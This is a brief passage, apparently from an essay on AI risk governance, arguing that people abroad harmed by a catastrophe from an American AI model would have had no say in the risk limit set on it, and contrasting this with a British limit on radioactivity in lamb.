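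The line does not settle which citizens should decide. A limit on radioactivity in British lamb mainly concerned people who ate or sold the meat. A catastrophe caused by an American model could kill people in Kenya, Peru and Bangladesh, who can't vote in American elections and would have had no say in the limit set on the model's risk.
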